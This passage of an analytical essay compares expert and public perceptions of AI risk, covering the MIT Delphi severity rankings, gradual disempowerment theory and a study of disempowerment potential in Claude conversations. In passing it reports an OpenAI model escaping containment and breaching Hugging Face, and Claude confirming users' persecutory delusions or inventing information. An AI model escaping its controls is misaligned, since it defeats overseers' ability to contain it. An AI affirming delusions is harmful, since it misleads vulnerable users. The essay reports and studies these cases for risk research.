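|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
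| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The other seven areas are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, one of the two research groups that ran the study.

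An average then turns each set of points into a single score. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20 percent chance of negligible harm, 30 percent of minor, 30 percent of substantial, 15 percent of severe and 5 percent of catastrophic harm. Multiplying each level's number, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding up the results gives a score of 2.55. These five risks scored highest, on the assumption that governments and companies add no new safeguards:

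| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralization" means that whoever owns powerful AI gains wealth and control at everyone else's expense.

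Panellists put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. In a second scenario, where governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, five stayed above 10 percent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5 percent.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautions against combining these figures, because the categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a bioweapon, for example, the same disaster would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Eighteen risks of 10 percent each would make at least one catastrophe about 85 percent likely if they were independent.

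### Reading the severity scores

The order of the top five means very little because only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separate first from fifth, and the intervals for catastrophe overlap.

More seriously, the average treats the steps between levels as equal, although each step up multiplies the financial loss by roughly a hundred. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of doing negligible or catastrophic harm. Yet the first will cause fewer than a hundred casualties, while the second has a 50 percent chance of killing more than a million people. The score is therefore a poor guide to expected harm, which is what we would ideally compare with the public's response.

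False information is in the top five because of this method. Its chance of catastrophe is the lowest of the five, and lower than that of at least two risks outside the top five: AI pursuing its own goals (about 17 percent) and governance failure (about 14 percent). It still ranks fifth because panellists expect it to cause so much harm short of catastrophe. Excluding catastrophic outcomes, its average severity is about 3.2, compared with 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

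"Catastrophe" also covers very different outcomes. Either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion is enough, which values a life at $100,000. One panellist wrote that AI-enabled financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. If so, the scale puts today's fraud on the same level as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

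The probabilities may be too high as well. Specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 invited experts whose responses the researchers could track, 163 took part. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for a far worse catastrophe, with about 800 million deaths. Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that co-author Peter Slattery presents the results as a list of things worth attention now and does not claim that they will happen.

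Exaggeration by the panel would distort the ranking only if it was greater for some risks than for others. That could have happened, because different people rated different risks, and some risks are much easier to picture as a disaster than others.

### Overreliance: eighth by concern, 20th by severity

The study's second ranking differs from the first on one of the slow harms. Saeri and colleagues asked all panellists, whatever their speciality, to pick the three risks that most concerned them over the same five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8 percent of panellists), followed by power centralization (23.5 percent) and disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1 percent). Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6 percent with loss of consensus reality, in which personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.

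Overreliance ranked eighth on this list but only 20th by severity. The category covers people who trust AI too much, depend on it emotionally or practically, or use it where a mistake could be dangerous, such as in a medical emergency.

Saeri and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that people can overestimate the importance of risks outside their own field. Only 111 of the 272 panellists claimed expertise in overreliance, but all 272 could pick it as a top concern. Most panellists presumably know people who rely heavily on chatbots, so examples come to mind easily. If this explanation is right, the specialists' lower rating is more accurate.

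The other explanation, which is more convincing, is that panellists care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture. None of the scale's ten areas covers lost skills, emotional dependence or weaker ties between people, which make up much of the category. A panellist who expected AI to leave most adults unable to write a letter unaided would have had to express this as a financial loss or a violation of rights. Overreliance can also kill people or cost money, but the scale captures only those harms.

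Saeri and colleagues accept this reasoning for another risk on their list. They left the welfare of AI systems out of their main charts because the scale did not cover harm to an AI, and they caution against reading its low rating as meaning it is unimportant. Overreliance has a milder version of the same problem, but they kept it in the ranking. They also concede that panellists may find it easier to imagine the thresholds for security disasters than for gradual social change.

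The panellists' written comments suggest that they added up harm in different ways. One who rated overreliance mentioned lawyers who had filed briefs with invented citations, and reckoned that a single case could easily cost $10,000, the bottom of the "minor" level. The comment on scams counted a year of losses across the whole world. Counting case by case makes any widespread harm look small, just as radon looks harmless one house at a time. Two comments are too few to show how most panellists counted, but the wording of the question allowed either method.

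The two questions also lead people to consider different things. A person asked for top concerns may consider how hard a harm is to undo or how few people are working on it. One panellist picked overreliance because it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". Another picked loss of human agency partly because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years". Both questions covered the same five years, so the short horizon doesn't explain any of the gap, though it may have caused every slow harm to be ranked lower on both lists.

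Both rankings could also be right. A harm can be common, near at hand and worrying without ever becoming a disaster, which would explain why it ranks eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

Loss of human agency is the category closest to gradual disempowerment. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines it as handing key decisions to AI, or letting AI make decisions that reduce human control, which may leave people disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled". The category ranks outside the top five on both lists. One panellist gave it a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, or 5 percent with mitigations, reasoning that cheap safeguards seldom address gradual disempowerment. Another warned that society might come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and be unable to switch them off to find out what had gone wrong.

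### What members of the public worry about

Slow harms do not trail in the same way in polls of the public. In a survey of 51,993 Americans by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, 64 percent worried about job loss, 56 percent about cognitive dependency (relying on AI to do one's thinking), and 52 percent about misinformation. Respondents could evidently express more than one worry. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the four-point gap between dependency and misinformation in a sample this large, but a large sample doesn't necessarily represent the country.

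The Pew Research Center found similar unease in June 2025, when 53 percent of American adults expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and 16 percent expected AI to improve it. Whatever the evidence on loss of skill, the public is already familiar with the idea that AI could cause it, whereas many people still don't know that radon is a risk.

People know less about what happens before an AI product reaches them. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short scenarios about Waso, a chatbot they invented so that opinions of real products such as ChatGPT would not affect the answers. In one scenario, a user asks Waso for nut-free recipes because a dinner guest has an allergy. In another, a user needs trivia questions about African countries. The 24 scenarios illustrated 12 kinds of failure, and eight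 specialists in responsible AI checked which failures each scenario showed.

Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts. They were often unaware of failures that began with developers' choices about design and release, such as how they collect and use data. People can evidently be good at using a chatbot and know little about how it was made. The result fits the idea that people overlook what they cannot observe, but the study did not test whether they overlook slow changes in society, which differ from flaws in a company's data collection.

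Its design would have made that difficult. Li and colleagues based their scenarios on publicly reported incidents, so they could not easily include a harm that never produces an incident. They also left out one known failure, AI's heavy use of resources, because it rarely shows up in a single exchange between a user and a chatbot. This was sensible for a survey built on scenarios, but it means that the first attenuation feature, the lack of a datable event, can keep a risk out of the research as well as the newspapers.

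Li and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which the public seems less alarmed. Tolsdorf and colleagues found that people thought most risks of chatbots were unlikely, except for unhelpful answers and misinformation. Oppenlaender and colleagues found that people knew about the risks of AI image generators to society, such as job losses, but were "oblivious" to the risks to themselves, such as legal trouble over copyright. Poll respondents who call dependence on AI a serious problem may therefore be thinking of other people's dependence.

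Views about who is responsible could weaken the response further. Li and colleagues report that an online survey by David and colleagues found that American adults gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility for governing AI than they gave corporations. The Delphi panel assigned most of the responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and at most a moderate share to users. If people see dependence on a chatbot as the user's own fault, they may not be angry with its maker, even though a chatbot, unlike natural radon, has one.

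### Matching the two lists

The table pairs the three worries from Anthropic's survey with the nearest categories in the Delphi study, and adds one expert priority that matches none of the three.

| Public worry | Nearest expert category | Place by severity | Place among top concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss (64%) | Inequality and unemployment | Outside top 5 | Outside top 5 |
| Cognitive dependency (56%) | Overreliance | 20th | 8th |
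| Cognitive dependency (56%) | Loss of human agency | Outside top 5 | Outside top 5 |
| Misinformation (52%) | False information | 5th | Outside top 5 |
| Misinformation (52%) | Loss of consensus reality | Outside top 5 | Joint 4th |
| No counterpart | Power centralization | 4th | 2nd |

Job loss looks amplified because it is the most common of the three public worries and is in neither of the experts' top fives. But the public's concern is not obviously excessive if risks are judged by how dangerous they would remain after mitigation. Inequality and unemployment is one of the five risks that panellists thought would still carry a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps because they regarded it as less severe than a cyberattack but harder to prevent.

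Cognitive dependency also looks amplified, more strongly if we use severity than if we use top concerns. More than half of Americans worry about it, while specialists ranked it 20th out of 24 for severity. But the severity scale is less suited to this risk than to any other, so the low ranking is only weak evidence that the public is overreacting. We can be more confident that public concern about dependency isn't attenuated. That concern may not change behavior, as with radon testing, and someone who worries about depending on AI may still use a chatbot first thing every morning.

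Expert ratings and public worry match most closely on misinformation, and the experts may be even more concerned than the table suggests. The Delphi study divides what most people would call misinformation into false information that AI spreads by accident, deliberate disinformation campaigns and the loss of consensus reality. Panellists could pick only three risks, so the division split their votes. Between 22.1 and 43.7 percent chose at least one of disinformation and loss of consensus reality, depending on how many chose both. A single combined category would probably have overtaken weapons and cyberattacks, which ranked first at 26.8 percent.

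Experts placed power centralization near the top of both lists, but it matches none of the three public worries. It is the best candidate for attenuation in this comparison, though the evidence is thin. Respondents can't express a worry that a questionnaire doesn't mention, and people who distrust technology companies or resent billionaires may have the same concern but call it something else. Competitive dynamics is similarly hard to judge. Slattery calls it a risk that creates other risks, and people usually worry about the harm itself, such as an unsafe product, before they worry about the rivalry that led to it.

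The three public worries match only one part of the definition of loss of human agency. That part, enfeebled minds, overlaps with cognitive dependency, which clearly concerns the public. None of the three worries corresponds to the other part, people losing control over decisions, so the 56 percent figure is weak evidence that Americans are alert to gradual disempowerment.

All these comparisons are limited because the two groups answered different questions. The panel estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030, while survey respondents who worry about jobs may be thinking of next year or of their grandchildren. The survey covered Americans, while the panel was international, though 79 percent of its members came from Europe and North America. Ranking risks by the share of respondents who worry about them can also obscure how widespread a worry is, since 52 percent is a lot of people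 even if other risks worry more.

Asking both groups the same questions removes some of these problems. The Pew Research Center did this in 2024 with 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, and reported the results in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Similar shares of both groups were highly concerned that AI would give people inaccurate information (66 percent of the public and 70 percent of the experts). The public was much more likely than the experts to be highly concerned about job loss (56 and 25 percent) and about AI weakening the connections between people (57 and 37 percent).

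Pew's results support the pattern in the table. Experts and the public agree on misinformation, but the public is more worried about jobs and about a slow social harm similar to overreliance. If ordinary people simply failed to notice gradual damage, we would expect the reverse. This doesn't mean the experts are right, and there is no death count that could show either group to be wrong. Pew's experts worked on AI, and knowing how to build a language model gives a person no special insight into labour markets or friendship. They also earn their living from the technology, and a weak response to a risk is more likely when the people exposed to it also benefit.

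### Do catastrophe stories crowd out other worries?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention away from harm that AI is already causing. If they are right, publicity about an acute risk would attenuate the chronic risks.

Existential risk is the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control over its future. In one survey of AI researchers, only 3 percent named this as their main worry. That figure can't be directly compared with the Delphi panel's estimate of about 17 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI pursuing its own goals, because a catastrophe in that study can fall far short of extinction and its panellists specialize in risk. The survey also asked about researchers' main worry, not about probability. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster may still name misinformation because they are sure of it. The 3 percent figure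 therefore doesn't show how many researchers take existential risk seriously.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks crowd out concern about immediate harms in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, people read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than catastrophic risks.

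This is good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry to share out. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because the researchers measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines. It also applies only to people's concern. A front page has one lead story and a legislature has limited days in session, so stories about catastrophe could displace slower harms from both even if no reader became less worried about those harms.

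To test this, researchers would have to count news stories about each kind of AI risk and compare the counts with an independent estimate of harm, much as Renn and his colleagues did for 128 hazard events. A single article can only illustrate how the selection might work. MIT announced the Delphi results on June 3, 2026. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) appeared on July 27, a week after news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and it mentioned the breach as a reason the findings mattered.

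A risk event thus gave reporters a reason to cover a study of 24 risks, most of which had nothing to do with escaped models. The headline covered only five of the 24, leaving out overreliance and loss of human agency. Axios also reported that those five stood out for their higher probabilities of catastrophe, when they actually had the highest average severity. Readers could easily conclude that false information is more likely to end in catastrophe than an AI system pursuing its own goals, although the panel estimated the opposite.

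## Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy, the culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because companies, governments and individuals will each find reasons to use AI in place of humans. Many Americans worry that AI will take their jobs or weaken their ability to think, but neither worry is quite the same as the fear of losing this control.

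### Why institutions serve people

People openly steer institutions when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have less visible influence, because institutions can't run without them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a custom survives only if people pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they have needed human participation.

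Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship. Nobody has to plan this change, because a company that keeps its human staff on principle loses business to one that replaces them with AI. Eventually, the people who resist the pressure lose their positions to those who give in.

Most people's spending power comes from wages. If wages shrink, their choices as consumers matter less, and companies produce what the owners of AI will pay for. People have so far made most of the songs, stories and arguments in our culture and decided which ones to repeat. AI systems that write, recommend and hold conversations could do both, and could exploit human weaknesses. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has little financial reason to listen to its citizens. If it also uses AI to run its offices and police,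 it no longer depends on officials who might refuse an order.

Political scientists describe something similar in "rentier states", whose governments live on oil or mineral income and can therefore ignore the population. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, although it still depends on its workers for much else.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that we can't count on one institution to repair another, for example by having the state protect jobs, because companies that gain from replacing workers will use their profits to influence both policy and public opinion. If they succeed, their profits grow and they can exert more influence. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, where people form the values by which they govern everything else. As evidence that it has already begun, the paper asserts that recommendation algorithms have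 radicalized politics and shifted elections, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is too early to have measured most of the effect. Still, the order matters for attenuation, because layoffs give an early warning if the economy is affected first, but people may no longer mind them if culture has already changed.

People have influence when they can withhold something that others need, which is a more accurate account than the claim that institutions serve people because they need them. Slave plantations depended entirely on enslaved workers, who could not safely withhold their labour. Pensioners are among the voters whom politicians court most eagerly, even though nobody needs their labour, because they can withhold their votes. This account still supports the worry about gradual disempowerment, since withholding labour is pointless once a machine can do the work. But the outcome depends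 heavily on whether votes still give people influence after their labour no longer does.

### Earlier accounts of a slow catastrophe

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, already described a slow catastrophe alongside a sudden one. Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at getting what they can measure, at the expense of what they can't. For instance, an AI system might reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing more crime. This would hide a hazard unusually well, because official figures would improve while the situation got worse.

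The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes abrupt, "decisive" catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarizes the accumulative scenario as one in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each do limited damage but together wear down a society's resilience until it collapses. Gradual disempowerment need not end in collapse, because institutions could keep working very efficiently for purposes that are no longer human. An accumulative catastrophe would therefore give journalists many smaller crises to report along the way, whereas gradual disempowerment might look like a steady improvement in services.

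### How well the attenuation features fit

| Attenuation feature | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No datable event | Strong | Control passes to AI in many small steps |
| No identifiable victim | Partial | A journalist can interview a dismissed worker, but hardly a citizen who has lost a little influence |
| No one clearly to blame | Partial | Competition pushes everyone, but AI companies are visible targets |
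| Low dread | Partial | Each step seems mild, though permanent loss of control is frightening |
| Benefits to those exposed | Strong | People get useful help and cheaper services |
| Long delay | Strong | The worst effects could be decades away |
| No organized group raising the alarm | Partial | Unions campaign about jobs, but few people campaign about the wider loss of influence |
| No measured baseline | Strong | Researchers have no accepted measure of human influence |

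The lack of an event is the clearest match. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies such risks by their causes, also describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent or defining event. Job loss explains most of the partial fits, because it creates victims, gives people someone to blame and a reason to be afraid, and gives unions a motive to campaign.

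Scientists have not filtered out the signal. In 2025 a leading machine-learning conference accepted a version of the argument under the title *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. General news coverage followed in October 2026, 21 months after the original paper, when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. The next day, the technology site Futurism published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). Both articles reported warnings by researchers, so a hazard can evidently reach the news without a risk event. It may need help, though, since the CBS reporter held a fellowship funded by a nonprofit that exists to support journalism about AI. Two articles can't show how much coverage the subject gets overall, and headline writers have reasons to call a scenario unheard of even if it isn't.

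### Wouldn't humans notice?

Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection and answer "Not necessarily". They argue that pressure on each institution spreads to the others, which makes the change hard to resist. That explains why people who noticed the change might still fail to stop it, but not why they would fail to notice it. If this explanation is right, concern and coverage could both be high while action remained inadequate. Similarly, some New Jersey residents accepted that their homes might contain radon but didn't order a test.

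Other writers argue that people could miss the change entirely. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that subtle decreases in human control over weapons might go unnoticed until humans have already ceded authority. Moon and Boudreaux's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), a study for the research organization RAND, argues that the process is dangerous because no single change appears catastrophic. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments focus on visible crises while slow erosion continues. Sahoo also expects people to lose their abilities as they delegate more, until they can no longer resist. These arguments are all plausible, but none is an observation of people failing to notice.

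Unlike radon, which had no effect on the scientists who measured it, AI may change the stations that would have to carry a warning about it. A newspaper might use AI to decide which documents deserve a reporter's time, an agency to summarize complaints, and an expert to review the literature. Each could then pass on a weaker signal without knowing it, because no human saw what the AI left out. They may also lose the ability to check the AI's results, or come to depend on AI companies for income. Elected politicians may already have begun to rely on AI for their own words. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis suggesting that members of the British House of Commons use it to help write speeches.

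Relying on AI could help an agency detect a risk by finding a pattern in records that no human has time to read. A greater danger than reliance itself is that many stations will use the same few models. A journalist can often catch an agency's mistake because the two work from different information and habits. If both consult the same model, they may overlook the same thing. So far, this argument rests much more on reasoning than on measurements of how far this has already happened.

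### Job loss as symptom and mechanism

The best reason to doubt that society will attenuate gradual disempowerment is that job loss, its most visible part, is already the public's leading fear about AI. In Anthropic's survey, 64 percent of respondents were worried about it, and people can resist being replaced without knowing the argument Kulveit and colleagues make.

But people who worry about job loss may fear losing their income, or they may fear losing the bargaining power that comes from being needed. Someone who fears only for their income would be satisfied if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous allowance. By Kulveit and colleagues' reasoning, the allowance would replace people's income but not their bargaining power, since the payments would last only as long as whoever controlled the state wanted to make them, and recipients could not go on strike. The allowance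 might even make the problem harder to see, much as a hospital that handles each outbreak well can hide the spread of resistant bacteria.

If people respond by defending human jobs, they may protect their bargaining power without thinking about it. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI, which kept humans doing the work as well as getting paid. So the fear of job loss could be an adequate substitute for understanding gradual disempowerment, or a distraction from it, depending on the remedy people demand. The usual survey question about job loss can't distinguish these cases, but a survey could do so by asking how people would feel if AI took most jobs and everybody kept their present income.

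It is too early to say that people are amplifying the symptom, because nobody knows how many jobs AI will take. But Jedlička points out that amplification could occur, because whom the public holds responsible for a round of layoffs matters more politically than whether AI really caused it. A company that blames AI when it dismisses staff after bad business decisions would add to the alarm about jobs without telling people anything about who makes the decisions.

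### Why the process might correct itself

The prospect of losing customers may not stop companies from replacing their workers with AI. If every company dismissed its staff, people would have no wages to spend, but no single company can prevent this by keeping its own staff. Companies can also sell to one another, to governments and to the people who own AI.

Voters may be a stronger check. An official who loses an election has to leave whether or not the economy needs the voters' labour. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to weaken too, as wealthy companies gain influence over opinion and states depend less on their citizens. No direct precedent supports this prediction or rules it out, because there has never been a modern democracy in which hardly anyone's labour was needed.

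The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity, which factories took decades to exploit fully because owners first had to reorganize production around it. They argue that even if AI's abilities improve quickly, organizations can adopt them only as fast as people, rules and habits change, and will do so most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect many jobs to shift towards directing and supervising AI, which would keep humans in control.

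Slow adoption would give unions, courts and legislatures time to respond, but it wouldn't rule out gradual disempowerment, because a change that takes fifty years can end in the same place as one that takes five. Supervisors keep humans in control only if they can overrule the machine and sometimes do, and the competition that leads a company to replace its workers also gives it a reason to cut supervisors. Some kinds of adoption have also been fast. Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer that using a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a company around one.

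"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as inequality, concentrated power and damage to democracy matter more than runaway superintelligence. It disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether people can recover what they lose. Workers recovered a great deal after industrialization, but largely through strikes and votes, and a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. AI could reduce that need, so the historical record offers less reassurance about AI than about earlier machines.

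Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the damage. In these scenarios, people watch their own decline almost passively, whereas historically they have fought back. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already held hunger strikes and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than those earlier workers were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and an "AI-resistance movement".

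He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. One could answer that countries, like companies, compete, and that a state that holds back may come under pressure from one that doesn't.

Jedlička offers his historical cases as illustrations rather than predictions, and they support only part of his argument. The Luddites noticed what was happening to them and revolted, which is good evidence that replacement provokes resistance. But they lost, so their case is poor evidence that resistance succeeds. Even failed resistance matters for attenuation, because a riot or a strike has a date, participants and an opponent, which slow harms usually lack. If Jedlička is right about the conflict, few people will be able to overlook it, even if they misunderstand what it is about.

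The problem might also be solved by default if people manage to avoid other dangers from AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, lists this objection in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, rejected the objection in an August 2025 interview published by Wilbin. He argued that humans could still lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operator's goals, because competition would push the operators themselves in the wrong direction.

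Duvenaud, a prominent advocate of this view, put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. He defined doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could also include disasters other than gradual disempowerment. Other informed people are very unsure, and there is a serious case that AI will stay under control, so no estimate can serve as a benchmark. We can therefore call the present response too weak only if the pessimists are roughly right.

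### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that people were already handing over their judgement to AI. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

By their definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. Someone who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation is not disempowered in this sense. Neither is someone who simply takes a doctor's advice. A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation was of a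 kind that could lead to one of these outcomes. They rated each conversation from none to severe. Anthropic's own summary of the study gives these rates:

| Type of potential | A severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | A user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
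| Action distortion | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These fractions are small, but the number of conversations is very large. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Some users asked Claude for every message in a romance, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. Others told Claude they thought the authorities were following them, and it gave answers such as "CONFIRMED". In most cases, users asked for these scripts and verdicts without Claude pushing them to.

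The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as regret or a drastic step based on a false belief. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actual action distortion in 0.018 percent. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice turned out badly.

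The researchers had two Claude models read the 1.5 million transcripts, because there were too many for people to read and privacy rules would have prevented it. A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as most technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise. The study is also a small example of a station that depends on AI, since the researchers had to rely on Claude to find out whether people rely on Claude too much. Here AI strengthened the signal by making the study possible.

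### Users liked the conversations

Claude.ai users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three types of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because users rate some subjects more highly than others.

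Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that they had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave above-average ratings. These ratings are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether people notice the harm. Some recognize it after they have acted, while people with distorted beliefs tend not to recognize it at all. Part of the difference comes from the method, though, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of distorted actions.

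AI companies have used human ratings to train their models, which could reward disempowering answers. The researchers tested this on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite such answers. They took 32 answers to each prompt and selected among them using a preference model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. Ordinary training may therefore do little to prevent the problem, but the experiment doesn't suggest that it makes the problem worse.

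The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have bothered to complain about simple failures, which would have left personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings.

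### From individuals to societies

The study does not measure gradual disempowerment, as Sharma and colleagues make clear. They examined single conversations with one company's chatbot and didn't follow anyone over time. They note that the loss of influence Kulveit and colleagues describe could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. A person could have accurate beliefs and act on sincere values but still have no say in how the economy works.

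The measure is least sensitive in software development, where the economic argument is strongest. These conversations made up about 40 percent of the total and showed disempowerment potential in less than 1 percent of cases, compared with roughly 8 percent for relationships and lifestyle. But a company that replaces its programmers will do so through these technical conversations, in which nobody holds a false belief or betrays a value, so the measure might hardly change even if AI took over all the world's programming.

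Sharma and colleagues do suggest a connection. They expect teams of humans and AI to compete with humans working alone before AI systems compete with humans directly. If the teams are more productive but their output reflects the team members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still nominally do it. The conversation data show that some people accept scripts without much thought, but the argument depends on such people winning promotions or contracts, which the data don't show.

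### Attempts to measure human influence

A better measure would count decisions rather than conversations. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy as distinct from human labour, and the website *Tracking AI Influence* was set up to collect such figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many of these figures measure adoption, which can be good or bad for the people who adopt AI. If everyone uses AI to write code, programmers may have lost control of their work or gained more of it. The post suggests also interviewing the people concerned.

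Moon and Boudreaux offer the most precise approach so far. They borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups make decisions. In this theory, a coalition is "decisive" if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is "minimal" if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

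On a panel of five officials who approve grants by majority vote, any three form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions, all human. If AI systems replace two officials, there are still ten minimal coalitions, but only one is entirely human, so the three remaining officials must all agree to decide anything by themselves. If AI replaces a third official, no all-human coalition can decide a grant, and the three AI systems can decide every grant alone. Each replacement removes one human, but the third transfers control, so a count of how many people still work in an organization would miss the threshold.

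Besides replacing humans and giving votes to AI, Moon and Boudreaux identify a third route to lost agency, agenda control, in which AI determines which options reach the humans who decide. Agenda control is much harder to detect than the other two. If AI chose which five of a thousand applications the panel saw, all ten coalitions would still be human. An official who approves every recommendation from an AI system would also count as a full human member. The model also defines an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of people, so the measure detects concentrated power in general as well as power held by AI.

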